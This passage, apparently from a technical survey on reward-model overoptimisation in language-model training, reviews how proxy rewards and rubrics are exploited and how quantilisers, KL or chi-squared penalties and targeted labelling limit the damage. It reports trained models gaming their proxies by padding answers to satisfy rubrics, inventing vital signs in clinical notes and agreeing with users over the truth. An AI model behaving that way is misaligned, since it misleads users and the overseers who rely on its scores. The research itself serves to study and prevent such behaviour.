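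The reward model accurately captured how people had reacted to goodbyes in the past. The mistake was to assume that goodbyes made conversations satisfying, when they were only a sign that a conversation had gone well. The model's average error could have been very small, since "bye" appeared in fewer than one message in a hundred. The use of "bye" rose only fourfold, which is a visible nuisance rather than a collapse.

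Rubrics also have loopholes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model to check whether its answers met the rubric's criteria. On the medical answers Qwen gave before this training, the weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%.

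Under the weak checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the checker's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, though part of such a rise may reflect fewer genuine improvements rather than more mistakes. Under the strong checker, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%.

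The checkers' most common mistake was to credit a criterion that asked for two things when the answer supplied only one. This accounted for about a third of more than 53,000 wrong credits. The checkers also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted answers that were on the right general topic but never made the required point. Training made existing kinds of mistake more frequent but did not uncover new ones. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training and was nearly the same for both checkers.

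Optimisation, however, appears to have widened an initially modest difference in accuracy between the checkers. On the untrained model's answers, the weak checker wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one. During training, it gave about seven times as many wrong credits, although the two counts use slightly different definitions of a wrong credit.

### What the gold standard leaves out

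A more reliable checker does not help if the rubric itself omits something important. Even with the strong checker, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the rubric-based checker preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original on 78.4% (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including some statement. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, which satisfied more criteria but were less accurate and less concise.

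Optimisation was harmful by the rubric-free judges' standard but successful by the rubric's. Any experiment with a gold model has this ambiguity, because the gold model is also a proxy for what people want.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) partly defends the use of a gold judge by pointing out that a fixed bias shifts the whole gold-score curve by a constant, so it cannot make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. But a judge's bias may depend on the answer. A gold judge that rewards long answers, as the proxy does, will hide a real decline, and one that penalises length more than people do will show a decline that people would not notice.

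The first of these seems the greater risk when the gold model and the proxies have similar origins. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they acknowledge that correlations between reward models might make their results unrepresentative. They also note that their design ignores any difference between the labels and what people want. The gap between the proxy and what people want is therefore likely to be larger than the measured gap between proxy and gold, though no experiment described here measures it directly.

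An average gold score can also hide a particular failure. *CriticHack* (2026) optimises robot policies against visual reward models in a simulator. The simulator's state shows what the robot did, so no gold model is needed. In some cases the robots succeeded at their task more often while one specific kind of failure also became more frequent, which a curve of overall success would not show.

### Plateaus, declines and the range of optimisation

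Optimising a learned reward model does not always lead to a decline in performance. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall. In the rubric experiments, the panel's reward levelled off under the weak checker. On HealthBench, the same model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though it was still well above its starting point. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving when training stopped. The largest model trained with IPO hardly declined.

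Some of these differences may exist only because the experiments stopped at different points. By the best-of-n formula, a run that ends before d reaches a/2b shows only improvement, a run that ends near that point looks like a plateau, and only a longer run shows the decline. Gao and colleagues went to 60,000 draws in one experiment, while the 70-billion-parameter study stopped at 8,192 and did no policy training. Its exponential tilt only reweighted responses that the reference policy had already written, so it could not move more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats, from the pool.

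A true plateau is also possible. If higher scores stop indicating better answers, more optimisation only shifts probability among equally good answers and the true reward stays level, as with the ideal proxy in the theory. For the true reward to decline, the proxy's errors must favour worse answers. The same rubric can produce either pattern, depending on the checker or the standard of judgement.

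The features identified so far are fairly common before optimisation begins. Goodbyes appeared in 0.72% of the chat model's messages, and the weak checker wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. These errors are closer to being spread across many outputs than concentrated on one disastrous output, and their effects grew gradually enough for the researchers to notice them.

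That does not rule out sparse errors, because they would rarely appear in experiments of this size. The evaluation used 128 test prompts with 8,192 responses each, or about a million responses in total. A flaw that affects one response in a million would appear about once and leave the average curve unchanged.

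## Can testing a proxy show that it is safe to optimise?

Before optimising a proxy, a developer could sample outputs from the reference policy, ask experts to judge the true reward of each, and check that the proxy doesn't seriously overrate any of them. If the policy produces seriously overrated outputs with probability p, a sample of m outputs contains none with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, or about exp(−pm), which is 5% when pm is about 3. A developer who finds none in m samples can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/m.

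If 1,000 labels reveal no errors, an error rate of 0.3% is still plausible. The flaw in the worked example occurs with probability 0.1%, so a test with 1,000 labels would miss it 37% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes about 3,000 labels.

### How many labels each nat requires

A policy that produces only outputs from a set with probability p has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p). With K nats, an optimiser can therefore move wholly onto a set with probability exp(−K), and ruling out a flaw of that size takes about 3 × exp(K) clean labels:

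| KL divergence K (nats) | Probability of the set under the reference policy | Clean labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5% | 21 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 443 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 66,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 9.8 million |

Even these figures are too low for safety, because an optimiser can do damage without putting all its probability on a flaw in the proxy. With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy, it can put 53% of its probability on a set that the reference policy reaches once in 485 million draws. Ruling out a flaw that rare would take about 1.5 billion labels.

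Testing is much more informative when the density ratio is capped. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so if m labelled outputs contain no flaws, best-of-n returns a flawed output with probability at most 3n/m. Keeping this bound to 5% requires 60n labels, or 960 for best-of-16.

Finding a worthless output also takes fewer labels if experts label the outputs that optimisation selects. In the worked example, 3.1% of best-of-31 choices are worthless, so 97 labelled choices are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. With best-of-1,000, three are enough. The model generates about 3,000 outputs in each case, and the proxy scores all of them, but the experts label only the selected ones.

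If such a test finds no flaw, the result applies only to the policy that produced the outputs. Stronger optimisation may reach a rarer flaw, and a planner can reach outputs too rare to appear in any feasible number of draws, as in the lock with 20 choices.

### Repairing the proxy with a few labels

Finding a flaw helps only if the developer can correct it. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a procedure in which the developer labels m outputs drawn from some distribution ρ, uses the labels to correct the proxy, and then optimises against the corrected proxy. They ask which ρ makes the optimisation safest.

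In their simplest model, described earlier, bad outputs with total probability ε outscore the good output by a margin γ. Here there are N equally likely bad outputs, and labelling an output corrects only that output's score.

Almost every bad output needs a label, because optimisation shifts probability to the unlabelled ones. Suppose N = 100, ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. With no labels, the bad outputs together become as likely as the good one at a β of about 7, as before. If labels correct 99 of the 100, the remaining bad output becomes as likely as the good one at a β of about 11.5.

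Finding all N bad outputs is the "coupon collector" problem. If every draw is a bad output, seeing all N takes about N log N draws on average, or about 520 when N is 100. The reference policy produces a bad output only a fraction ε of the time, so it needs 1/ε times as many draws, or about 520,000 when ε is 0.001. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that any labelling distribution needs at least on the order of N log N draws, and that their proposed distribution achieves this.

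The N log N part comes from the assumption that each label corrects one output. A real reward model or rubric generalises, so a single example of a flaw might correct every output that shares it. The factor of 1/ε is harder to avoid, since it still takes about 1/ε draws from the reference policy to produce one example of the flaw.

### Building the envelope

The proposed distribution comes from the earlier limit on the loss under a KL penalty. That limit still holds with any labelling distribution ρ in place of the reference policy:

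loss ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(remaining error).

C is the largest density ratio, relative to ρ, of any policy on the path between the corrected proxy's tilt and the true reward's tilt. A good ρ keeps C small, but the designer does not know the path because it depends on the unknown true reward.

Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie in a known set of reward functions around the current proxy. Each function in the set has its own optimised policy. The *envelope* gives each output the highest probability it has under any of these policies. Dividing these values by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution.

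For example, suppose there are three outputs and two possible optimised policies, with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.09, 0.01, 0.90). The envelope is (0.90, 0.09, 0.90), with Z = 1.89, so the labelling distribution is about (0.48, 0.05, 0.48). No output is more than 1.89 times as likely under either policy as under this distribution. If the labels came from the first policy instead, the third output would be 90 times as likely under the second policy as under the first.

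No other distribution has a smaller worst-case ratio. For any ρ, the largest value of envelope/ρ is at least its average under ρ, and that average is Z. The argument goes back to Yuri Shtarkov's 1987 work on data compression.

To get a formula, the set must have a definite shape. Let s be an output's probability under the policy optimised against the current proxy. Corrections to the proxy may have a standard deviation of at most M under that policy, and may differ by at most S between any two outputs. The correction that raises an output's probability most is a bump on that output alone, with height

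σ = min(M/√(s(1 − s)), S).

A bump of height σ multiplies the output's odds, s/(1 − s), by exp(βσ). Its height in the envelope is therefore

s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−βσ)).

The envelope shifts probability towards outputs that the proxy-optimised policy rarely produces. It still starts from that policy, so the developer has to optimise the flawed proxy once to find out what to label. The developer can then sample from the envelope by drawing outputs from the optimised policy and rejecting some, or by training again with a bonus for rare outputs. Rejection is practical only when βS is moderate; in some of the paper's simulations, accepting one output would take more than 10⁴⁵ draws. Training with the bonus worked on small artificial problems, but nobody has yet shown that it works at scale for language models.

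### Invented vital signs

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The proxy was the larger Qwen3-8B, which scored each note for completeness on nine elements. It overrated notes with invented vital signs. For example, it gave 18 points out of 18 to a note that listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other figures, when the clinician had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

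GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for physicians and supplied the true rewards. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes, which came either from the reference policy or from the envelope. The researchers then trained the note writer on each rewritten rubric, with three random seeds. After 128 updates the results were:

| Measure | Untrained model | Labels from the reference policy | Labels from the envelope |
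|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, judged by GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, judged by the original proxy | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

The 95% intervals are 4.7% to 42.2% for the 19.8% figure and 0% to 4.2% for the 1.0% figure, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not. In runs that used the same labelled notes and varied only the training seed, the gap after 64 updates was smaller, at 15 severe fabrications against 10 in 128 notes. An earlier run with older models and a single seed gave 17.4% against 0.2%.

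Envelope labels prevented harm, but training on them barely improved quality over the untrained model. The two rewritten rubrics differed less than the theory suggests. Even the rubrics based on reference-policy notes included warnings against unsupported claims, and the one printed in full includes the rule that normal vitals do not justify invented figures. Those rubrics reduced the score for an invented vital sign, while the ones based on envelope notes gave the minimum score. The envelope labels seem to have conveyed both that the problem existed and how serious it was.

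This experiment is also weak evidence for the envelope specifically. The researchers aimed to accept 80% of the draws from the proxy-optimised policy, so the envelope's distribution was close to that policy's. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that labelling the policy's outputs directly did about as well after 64 updates. It produced 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes, against 4 for the envelope and 29 for the reference policy. Of the 24 notes each method had picked, 17 were the same.

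### Agreeing with the user

The second experiment is the trivia task described earlier, where optimising for agreement with the user raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The task has 58 questions with two possible answers each, so there are 116 answers to label. The researchers computed the optimised policy exactly instead of training it.

The error rate after optimisation was still 33.5% with 256 labelled draws from the reference policy, compared with 2.1% with 256 from the envelope. Collecting all 116 labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the reference policy (a lower bound, because 73 of 512 runs had not finished after 20,000 draws). The ratio is close to 1/ε, which is about 32 for an error rate of 3.1%. The envelope needs fewer draws because its settings make both answers to a question almost equally likely, so about half of its draws are wrong answers.

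Comparing the methods by number of draws exaggerates the saving in expert time, because many of the 14,000 draws repeat answers that already have labels and do not need checking again. With 58 distinct labels, the error rate was 36.9% for the reference policy and 19.4% for the envelope. With all 116, both methods reached 0.06%. In open-ended writing, exact repeats are rare, so the number of draws is a better guide to the expert time needed.

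Labelling the proxy-optimised policy's outputs took 1,055 draws to cover every answer, much closer to the number for the envelope than to the number for the reference policy. This method did badly only in a simulation with four bad outputs that the proxy overrated by different amounts, scoring them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. Nearly all the labels went to the output scored 8, and after the proxy was corrected on it, optimisation moved to the others. Labelling draws from the envelope found all four. A developer could also find and correct them one at a time by labelling, correcting and optimising in several rounds.

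The theory treats training as an exact exponential tilt, and the envelope minimises an upper bound on the loss, which may not minimise the loss itself. A more important limitation is the assumption that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this usually cannot be verified, and it fails when the proxy's error is unexpectedly large, which is the case a test should catch. Five of the six researchers list an affiliation with Abridge AI, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, and two of them did the work there as interns.

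### When the labels are biased

All these counts assume that the labels are correct. If experts make random mistakes on 1% of outputs, a test with 66,000 labels contains about 660 mistakes, and a few real flaws would be hard to pick out among them. If experts overrate the same outputs as the proxy, a test of any size can miss the proxy's errors.

In the single-author working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to quantify how biased feedback on a small subset of situations limits learning. He imagines two environments, + and −, whose true rewards differ only on a subset of "hard" prompts. A learner sees random prompts, each hard with probability α, and may ask which of two responses is better. On hard prompts, the answer favours the truly better response with probability ½ + b in environment + and ½ − b in environment −. On all other prompts, the answer is a coin flip.

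Let D be the value lost by following the best policy for the wrong environment. After m prompts, the paper's theorem gives every learner an expected loss, in at least one environment, of at least

(D/4) × exp(−m × α × κ), where κ = 4b × artanh(2b), or about 8b² when b is small.

The proof counts evidence. An answer on a hard prompt provides at most κ nats of evidence about which environment is the real one, and an answer on any other prompt provides none. Since about mα prompts are hard, the total is at most mακ. A standard inequality says that anyone with this much evidence picks the wrong environment with probability at least ¼ × exp(−mακ), and a wrong pick costs D. (This last step needs the cost to be D in both environments, whereas the paper defines it only for environment +.)

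With α = 1% and b = 0.1, the guaranteed loss is 0.11 × D after 1,000 prompts and less than 0.0001 × D after 10,000. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ only on the hard subset, so D cannot exceed α, and the guaranteed loss after 1,000 prompts is at most about 0.001. This loss stays small because the policy chooses responses but not prompts, so optimisation cannot make the hard subset more common. The theorem is therefore about slow learning from weak feedback, and does not explain how optimisation amplifies a rare error.

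Gaikwad then supposes that the learner has a flag that identifies hard prompts. The learner requests labels only for those prompts and takes a majority vote. With T labels, the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Tb²), so reducing the expected loss to a tenth of D takes about 115 labels when b = 0.1. Finding 115 hard prompts still takes about 11,500 draws when α = 1%, so the flag reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of draws. The theorems also do not show that a learner without a flag does worse, because the lower bound counts draws and already applies to learners that know which prompts are hard. The lower bound and the number of draws needed with the flag both grow in proportion to 1/(αb²).

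The definition of the feedback causes a more basic problem. Suppose, as in the paper's own example, that there are two responses, A and B, and that on hard prompts A is better in environment + and B is better in environment −. In environment +, answers favour A with probability ½ + b. In environment −, they favour the better response, B, with probability ½ − b, so they again favour A with probability ½ + b. The answers have the same distribution in both environments, so no method, including a majority vote, can use them to tell the environments apart, with or without a flag.

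Making the answers lean towards A in environment + and towards B in environment − could repair the theorem. But the feedback would then be right more often than not in both environments, so it would no longer be misleading, only noisy, and more labels can overcome noise. When feedback is misleading in the same way as the proxy, the developer needs a different source of information, such as a more careful expert or a check on the outcome. A flag would help by showing where to use that source. The paper specifies simulations but reports no results from them.

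### Do benchmark scores predict the result?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Whether this works has been in dispute since *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found only a weak link between accuracy and results.

The most favourable evidence comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result on these tests was 0.87.

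The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik's team trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained by direct preference optimisation on the same data averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to results close to 60.3. Some with higher scores led to much worse results, mainly because they came from a different base model than the language model being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

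The difference between the two methods fits the theory. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats and chooses among ordinary outputs, where average accuracy is informative. Reinforcement learning can go further, to outputs unlike any in the benchmark. The experiment may understate the difference, because the researchers report the best checkpoint from each training run, so if the true reward rose and then fell, they recorded the peak.

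Two 2026 papers report cases where benchmark accuracy did not predict how training would turn out. One of them, *R-Align* (2026), compares two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They scored 74.1 and 74.7 on one benchmark, 87.9 and 88.5 on a second, and 65.2 and 65.1 on a third. When each judge supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the reward rose steadily in both runs. But the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed in its average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. This is only one pair of judges, but it shows that training can turn out very differently with judges of nearly equal benchmark accuracy.

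*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain in true reward from training. Accuracy on prompts from the training set was a much better predictor. The study used a gold reward model to measure true reward and found similar trends with a second one. The two studies differ in optimisation method, prompts and standard of success, so this result conflicts less with the 0.87 figure than it seems to.

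Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Many training methods compare several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those with above-average rewards, so the policy learns little from a reward model that gives them all nearly the same score, even if the ranking is correct. Malik's team cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for the finding that this spread affects training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost constant rewards within each group of four responses, while a judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied rewards and produced the best policy. The check of reward variation covered only eight groups per judge, late in training. By then the policy may have learned to get top scores from the larger judge on every response,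 so the constant rewards could be a result of optimisation as well as a cause of poor learning.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, are more optimistic. They consider a full training run for every candidate prohibitively expensive, so they predict the result from cheaper tasks that measure agreement with human preferences and with verifiably correct answers. LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous models, reports that in their experiment nine reward models each chose among responses to 8,000 prompts, a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from each set of choices, and people cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models. Human votes are a better standard than a gold reward model. But with only nine reward models, a correlation as large as 0.67 would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward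 Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of optimised policies.

On balance, benchmark scores are useful for rejecting poor reward models and for choosing one for light best-of-n sampling, but they are a poor guide to which of several good reward models will remain reliable during training. These benchmarks are also too small to reveal rare flaws. Even a perfect score on 1,865 prompts would leave an error rate of 0.16% plausible, and the best reward model that Malik's team tested scored 84.1%.

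### Tests closer to optimisation

Several proposals change what the test measures. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* recommends spending a fixed labelling budget on more responses per prompt instead of more prompts, which makes the test more like the choice an optimiser faces. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its measure on how the true reward changes under best-of-n. This includes the selection effect directly, but only up to the largest n tested.

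*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) selects the pairs of responses on which two reward models disagree most and asks people to judge those pairs. If the models disagree strongly, at least one of them is wrong, so each label is likely to expose an error. But this method misses errors that both models share, and reward models trained on similar data may share many.

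*PoEM* (2026) predicts the result of optimising a reward model, without running the optimisation, by combining policies already trained on other reward models. This may work because, if one reward is a weighted sum of others, its exponential tilt is a weighted product of theirs. The target was a policy trained on a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the prediction combined five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family. The combination achieved the whole gain in proxy reward. On 325 of 347 prompts, it was closer to the target policy than a second policy trained on the target's reward model was.

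Such a forecast could supply outputs for experts to label without first training a model on a suspect proxy, but it depends on having similar reward models. The five smaller reward models had learned from the same preference data as the target. A weighted sum of their scores explained 87% of the variation in the target's scores among responses to the same prompt, compared with 55% for nine reward models from other groups. Those figures were measured on responses from the reference model, so an error that only the target makes on rare outputs would barely affect them, and the forecast could miss it.

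## Which ways of optimising limit the loss?

A proxy can pass every test that is practical to run and still badly overrate a rare output. Because the overestimate is E_ref[w × e], a developer can limit the loss by keeping the density ratio w small, so that optimisation cannot give a rare error much weight, or by reducing the error e on the outputs that optimisation favours.

### Sampling from the top fraction

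A *quantiliser* limits the density ratio directly. It ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and samples at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor introduced the idea as a safer alternative to maximisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), suggests using a distribution of actions that a human would be likely to take as the reference policy.

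Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other output gets probability zero. Therefore

E_opt|e| = E_ref[w × |e|] ≤ (1/q) × E_ref|e| = ε/q.

In the worked example, 0.1% of responses are worthless but score 1.1, and the average error is 0.0011. With q = 1%, the top fraction consists of the worthless responses (0.1% of all responses) and the best ordinary ones (0.9%), so the quantiliser returns a worthless response 10% of the time. The expected error is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, which equals the limit of 0.0011/0.01. The ordinary responses in the top fraction are worth 0.9955 on average, so the expected true value is 0.9 × 0.9955, or about 0.90.

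A less selective quantiliser does better here. The true value peaks at 0.956 when q is about 4.5%, compared with a peak of 0.939 for best-of-n. If q is too small, the quantiliser selects worthless responses again. At q = 0.2%, half the responses are worthless and the true value is about where it started, and at q = 0.1%, all of them are worthless.

Taylor also proved that no rule offers a better trade-off if the costs are unknown. Suppose the designer knows only that some non-negative cost, missing from the proxy, is small on average under the reference policy. That cost might fall entirely on the output whose probability has risen most. The expected cost is therefore guaranteed to stay within 1/q times its original level only if no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. Among policies within this limit, the quantiliser has the highest proxy value, because it puts as much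 probability as allowed on the highest-scoring outputs.

The guarantee depends on whether "small on average" refers to signed or absolute error. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) assumes a limit k on the average signed error under the reference policy. If the proxy value is never below the true value, a quantiliser's true value is at least its proxy value minus k/q. If the proxy value can be below the true value by any amount, there is no guarantee, because huge underestimates can cancel huge overestimates in the average. A limit on the mean absolute error avoids this problem, since the derivation of the ε/q bound holds whatever the signs of the errors.

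### What the cap costs

A quantiliser can also miss good outputs. If an excellent answer has probability one in 10,000 under the reference policy, a quantiliser with q = 1% returns it at most 1% of the time, even with a perfect proxy.

Suppose the reference policy's proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting ε/q from the quantiliser's proxy value gives the lowest true value it could have:

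| Fraction q | Proxy value | Guaranteed true value, average error 0.01 | Guaranteed true value, average error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 | 1.74 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 | 2.57 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 | 2.37 |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the proxy value by less than one standard deviation but allows ten times as much error. With a more accurate proxy, q can be smaller, but in this example cutting the average error tenfold improves the best guarantee by only about 0.9.

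The reference policy also has to be acceptable. If it causes a disaster once in 1,000 outputs, a quantiliser with q = 1% could cause one in every ten outputs. Quantilising does give some protection against delegation. An agent that only needs a good enough result might build a second agent that maximises the proxy, since that would probably work. MIRI points out that a quantiliser will usually avoid this if the reference policy hardly ever does it.

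### Quantilising over many steps

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers perform poorly in repeated games. The lock with 20 choices illustrates one way this can happen. The reference policy turns at random, and the proxy overrates the state reached by always turning left. Suppose a planner ranks the two turns by the proxy reward they can lead to, and the agent always takes the top half, which is the left turn. Each choice has a density ratio of only 2, but over the whole path the ratios multiply to 2²⁰, about a million. The agent turns left 20 times and its true return is 0.

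Quantilising whole episodes avoids this. With q = 1%, the agent reaches the flawed state at most once in 10,000 episodes and earns a true return of about 0.79, compared with 0.5 for random choices and 1 for the best policy. However, the agent chooses only among episodes that random play might produce. A designer who knows the environment can instead penalise the largest ratio of state visits, and a computer can find the best policy under such a penalty in polynomial time.

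*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent whose observed reward is wrong in some states. It proves a guarantee for a quantilising agent that spreads its time evenly, on average, over all m states with an observed reward of at least δ. If k of these states are corrupt and have a true reward of 0, the agent's average true reward is at least δ × (1 − k/m). With δ = 0.9 and ten corrupt states out of 1,000, this bound is 0.891. A maximiser might instead spend all its time in one corrupt state. The guarantee can be much weaker in environments where no policy can stay in high-reward states for long.

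Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball. The quantilisers learned to imitate the recorded episodes with the highest proxy rewards. On all three tasks, they beat an agent trained to maximise the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, the quantiliser with q = 1% did much better on hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One possible reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games.

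### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the density ratio, so it can allow a very large ratio on a rare output. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference policy. In the worked example, this quantiliser returns a worthless response 10% of the time, but another policy with the same KL divergence could return one 75% of the time.

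That policy is the worst case, and the exponential tilt, which is the exact solution of training with a KL penalty, does better. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, its density ratio is at most exp(β), so a β of 4.6 guarantees the same cap of 100 as a quantiliser with q = 1%. At larger β, the guarantee weakens exponentially. At its best setting in the worked example, the tilt reaches a true value of about 0.88, less than the quantiliser's 0.956 or best-of-n's 0.939. It returns a worthless response 3.8% of the time and also leaves more probability on mediocre ones. (When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL divergence allows an enormous overestimate.)

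Early stopping limits how far optimisation goes, but does not control which outputs become more likely along the way. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping, and did not measurably improve that score at a given KL divergence.

The developer also has to know when to stop optimising. The proxy value cannot show this, because it keeps rising even when the true value falls. A rule based on the amount of preference data can suggest how the KL budget should grow with that amount, but not how large the budget should be. Checking the true reward directly takes expert labels. In the worked example, the true value falls from 0.939 at 31 draws to 0.896 at 100, and the developer would need about 240 labelled outputs at each setting for that difference to reach two standard errors.

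### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan use the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large density ratios much more heavily, to turn the correlation between proxy and true reward into a guarantee. Let ρ be that correlation under the reference policy, and let σ* and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. For any policy π whose outputs all have some probability under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

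(V(π) − V(π_ref))/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) × [(V̂(π) − V̂(π_ref))/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy is then ρ times the rescaled true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder u, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of u under π is E_ref[(w − 1) × u], which is at most √χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Subtracting the largest possible contribution of u from the gain in proxy reward gives the result.

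This limit is informative in the worked example, where the correlation ρ is 0.993 and √(1 − ρ²) is therefore 0.12. For best-of-31, the theorem guarantees a true value of at least 0.84, and the actual value is 0.94. For best-of-1,000, it guarantees only 0.28, and the actual value is 0.37.

If the right-hand side is above zero, optimisation has not caused harm. The theorem therefore suggests maximising

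V̂(π) − λ × √χ², with λ = σ̂ × √(1 − ρ²).

A designer can estimate ρ from labelled outputs of the reference policy. But if the sample misses the flaw in the worked example, the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero.

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the occupancy measure. The usual KL penalty compares only the action probabilities in each state. In their diabetes simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step but over time push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails, in general, to guarantee a lower limit on the true reward.

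Occupancy measures are hard to calculate, so the method estimates the density ratio with a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, whose reward includes a penalty based on the estimated ratio.

They tested this in five settings: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a language model, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy leaves out political costs. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appears to be watered. For the language model, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

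| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | Same as on actions | 7.07 |
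| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | Same as on actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not reported | 8.54 |

(For occupancy penalties, these are the better results of two versions, one that counts states and one that counts states and actions together. For the language model, a whole response counts as one action, so the two kinds of penalty coincide.)

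All the penalties prevented the severe losses that unpenalised training caused. The largest further improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, especially in the glucose task. The evidence that chi-squared is better than KL is more mixed. Chi-squared was clearly better in the tomato grid, but KL had the higher median in the pandemic task, and the difference for the language model was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

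Staying close to the reference policy can also limit improvement on the true reward. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the best penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic task they achieved only 21%.

### Is best-of-n good enough?

Best-of-n sampling is much simpler than any of these penalties, and two recent analyses disagree about whether it is good enough. In the 2025 analysis, Huang and colleagues measure performance by expected true reward and the proxy's accuracy by mean squared error. Let C be the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison, and let ε₂ be the square root of the mean squared error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and n is large enough, the gap between that policy and best-of-n is at most a constant times

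C × log(1/ε₂)/n + √n × ε₂.

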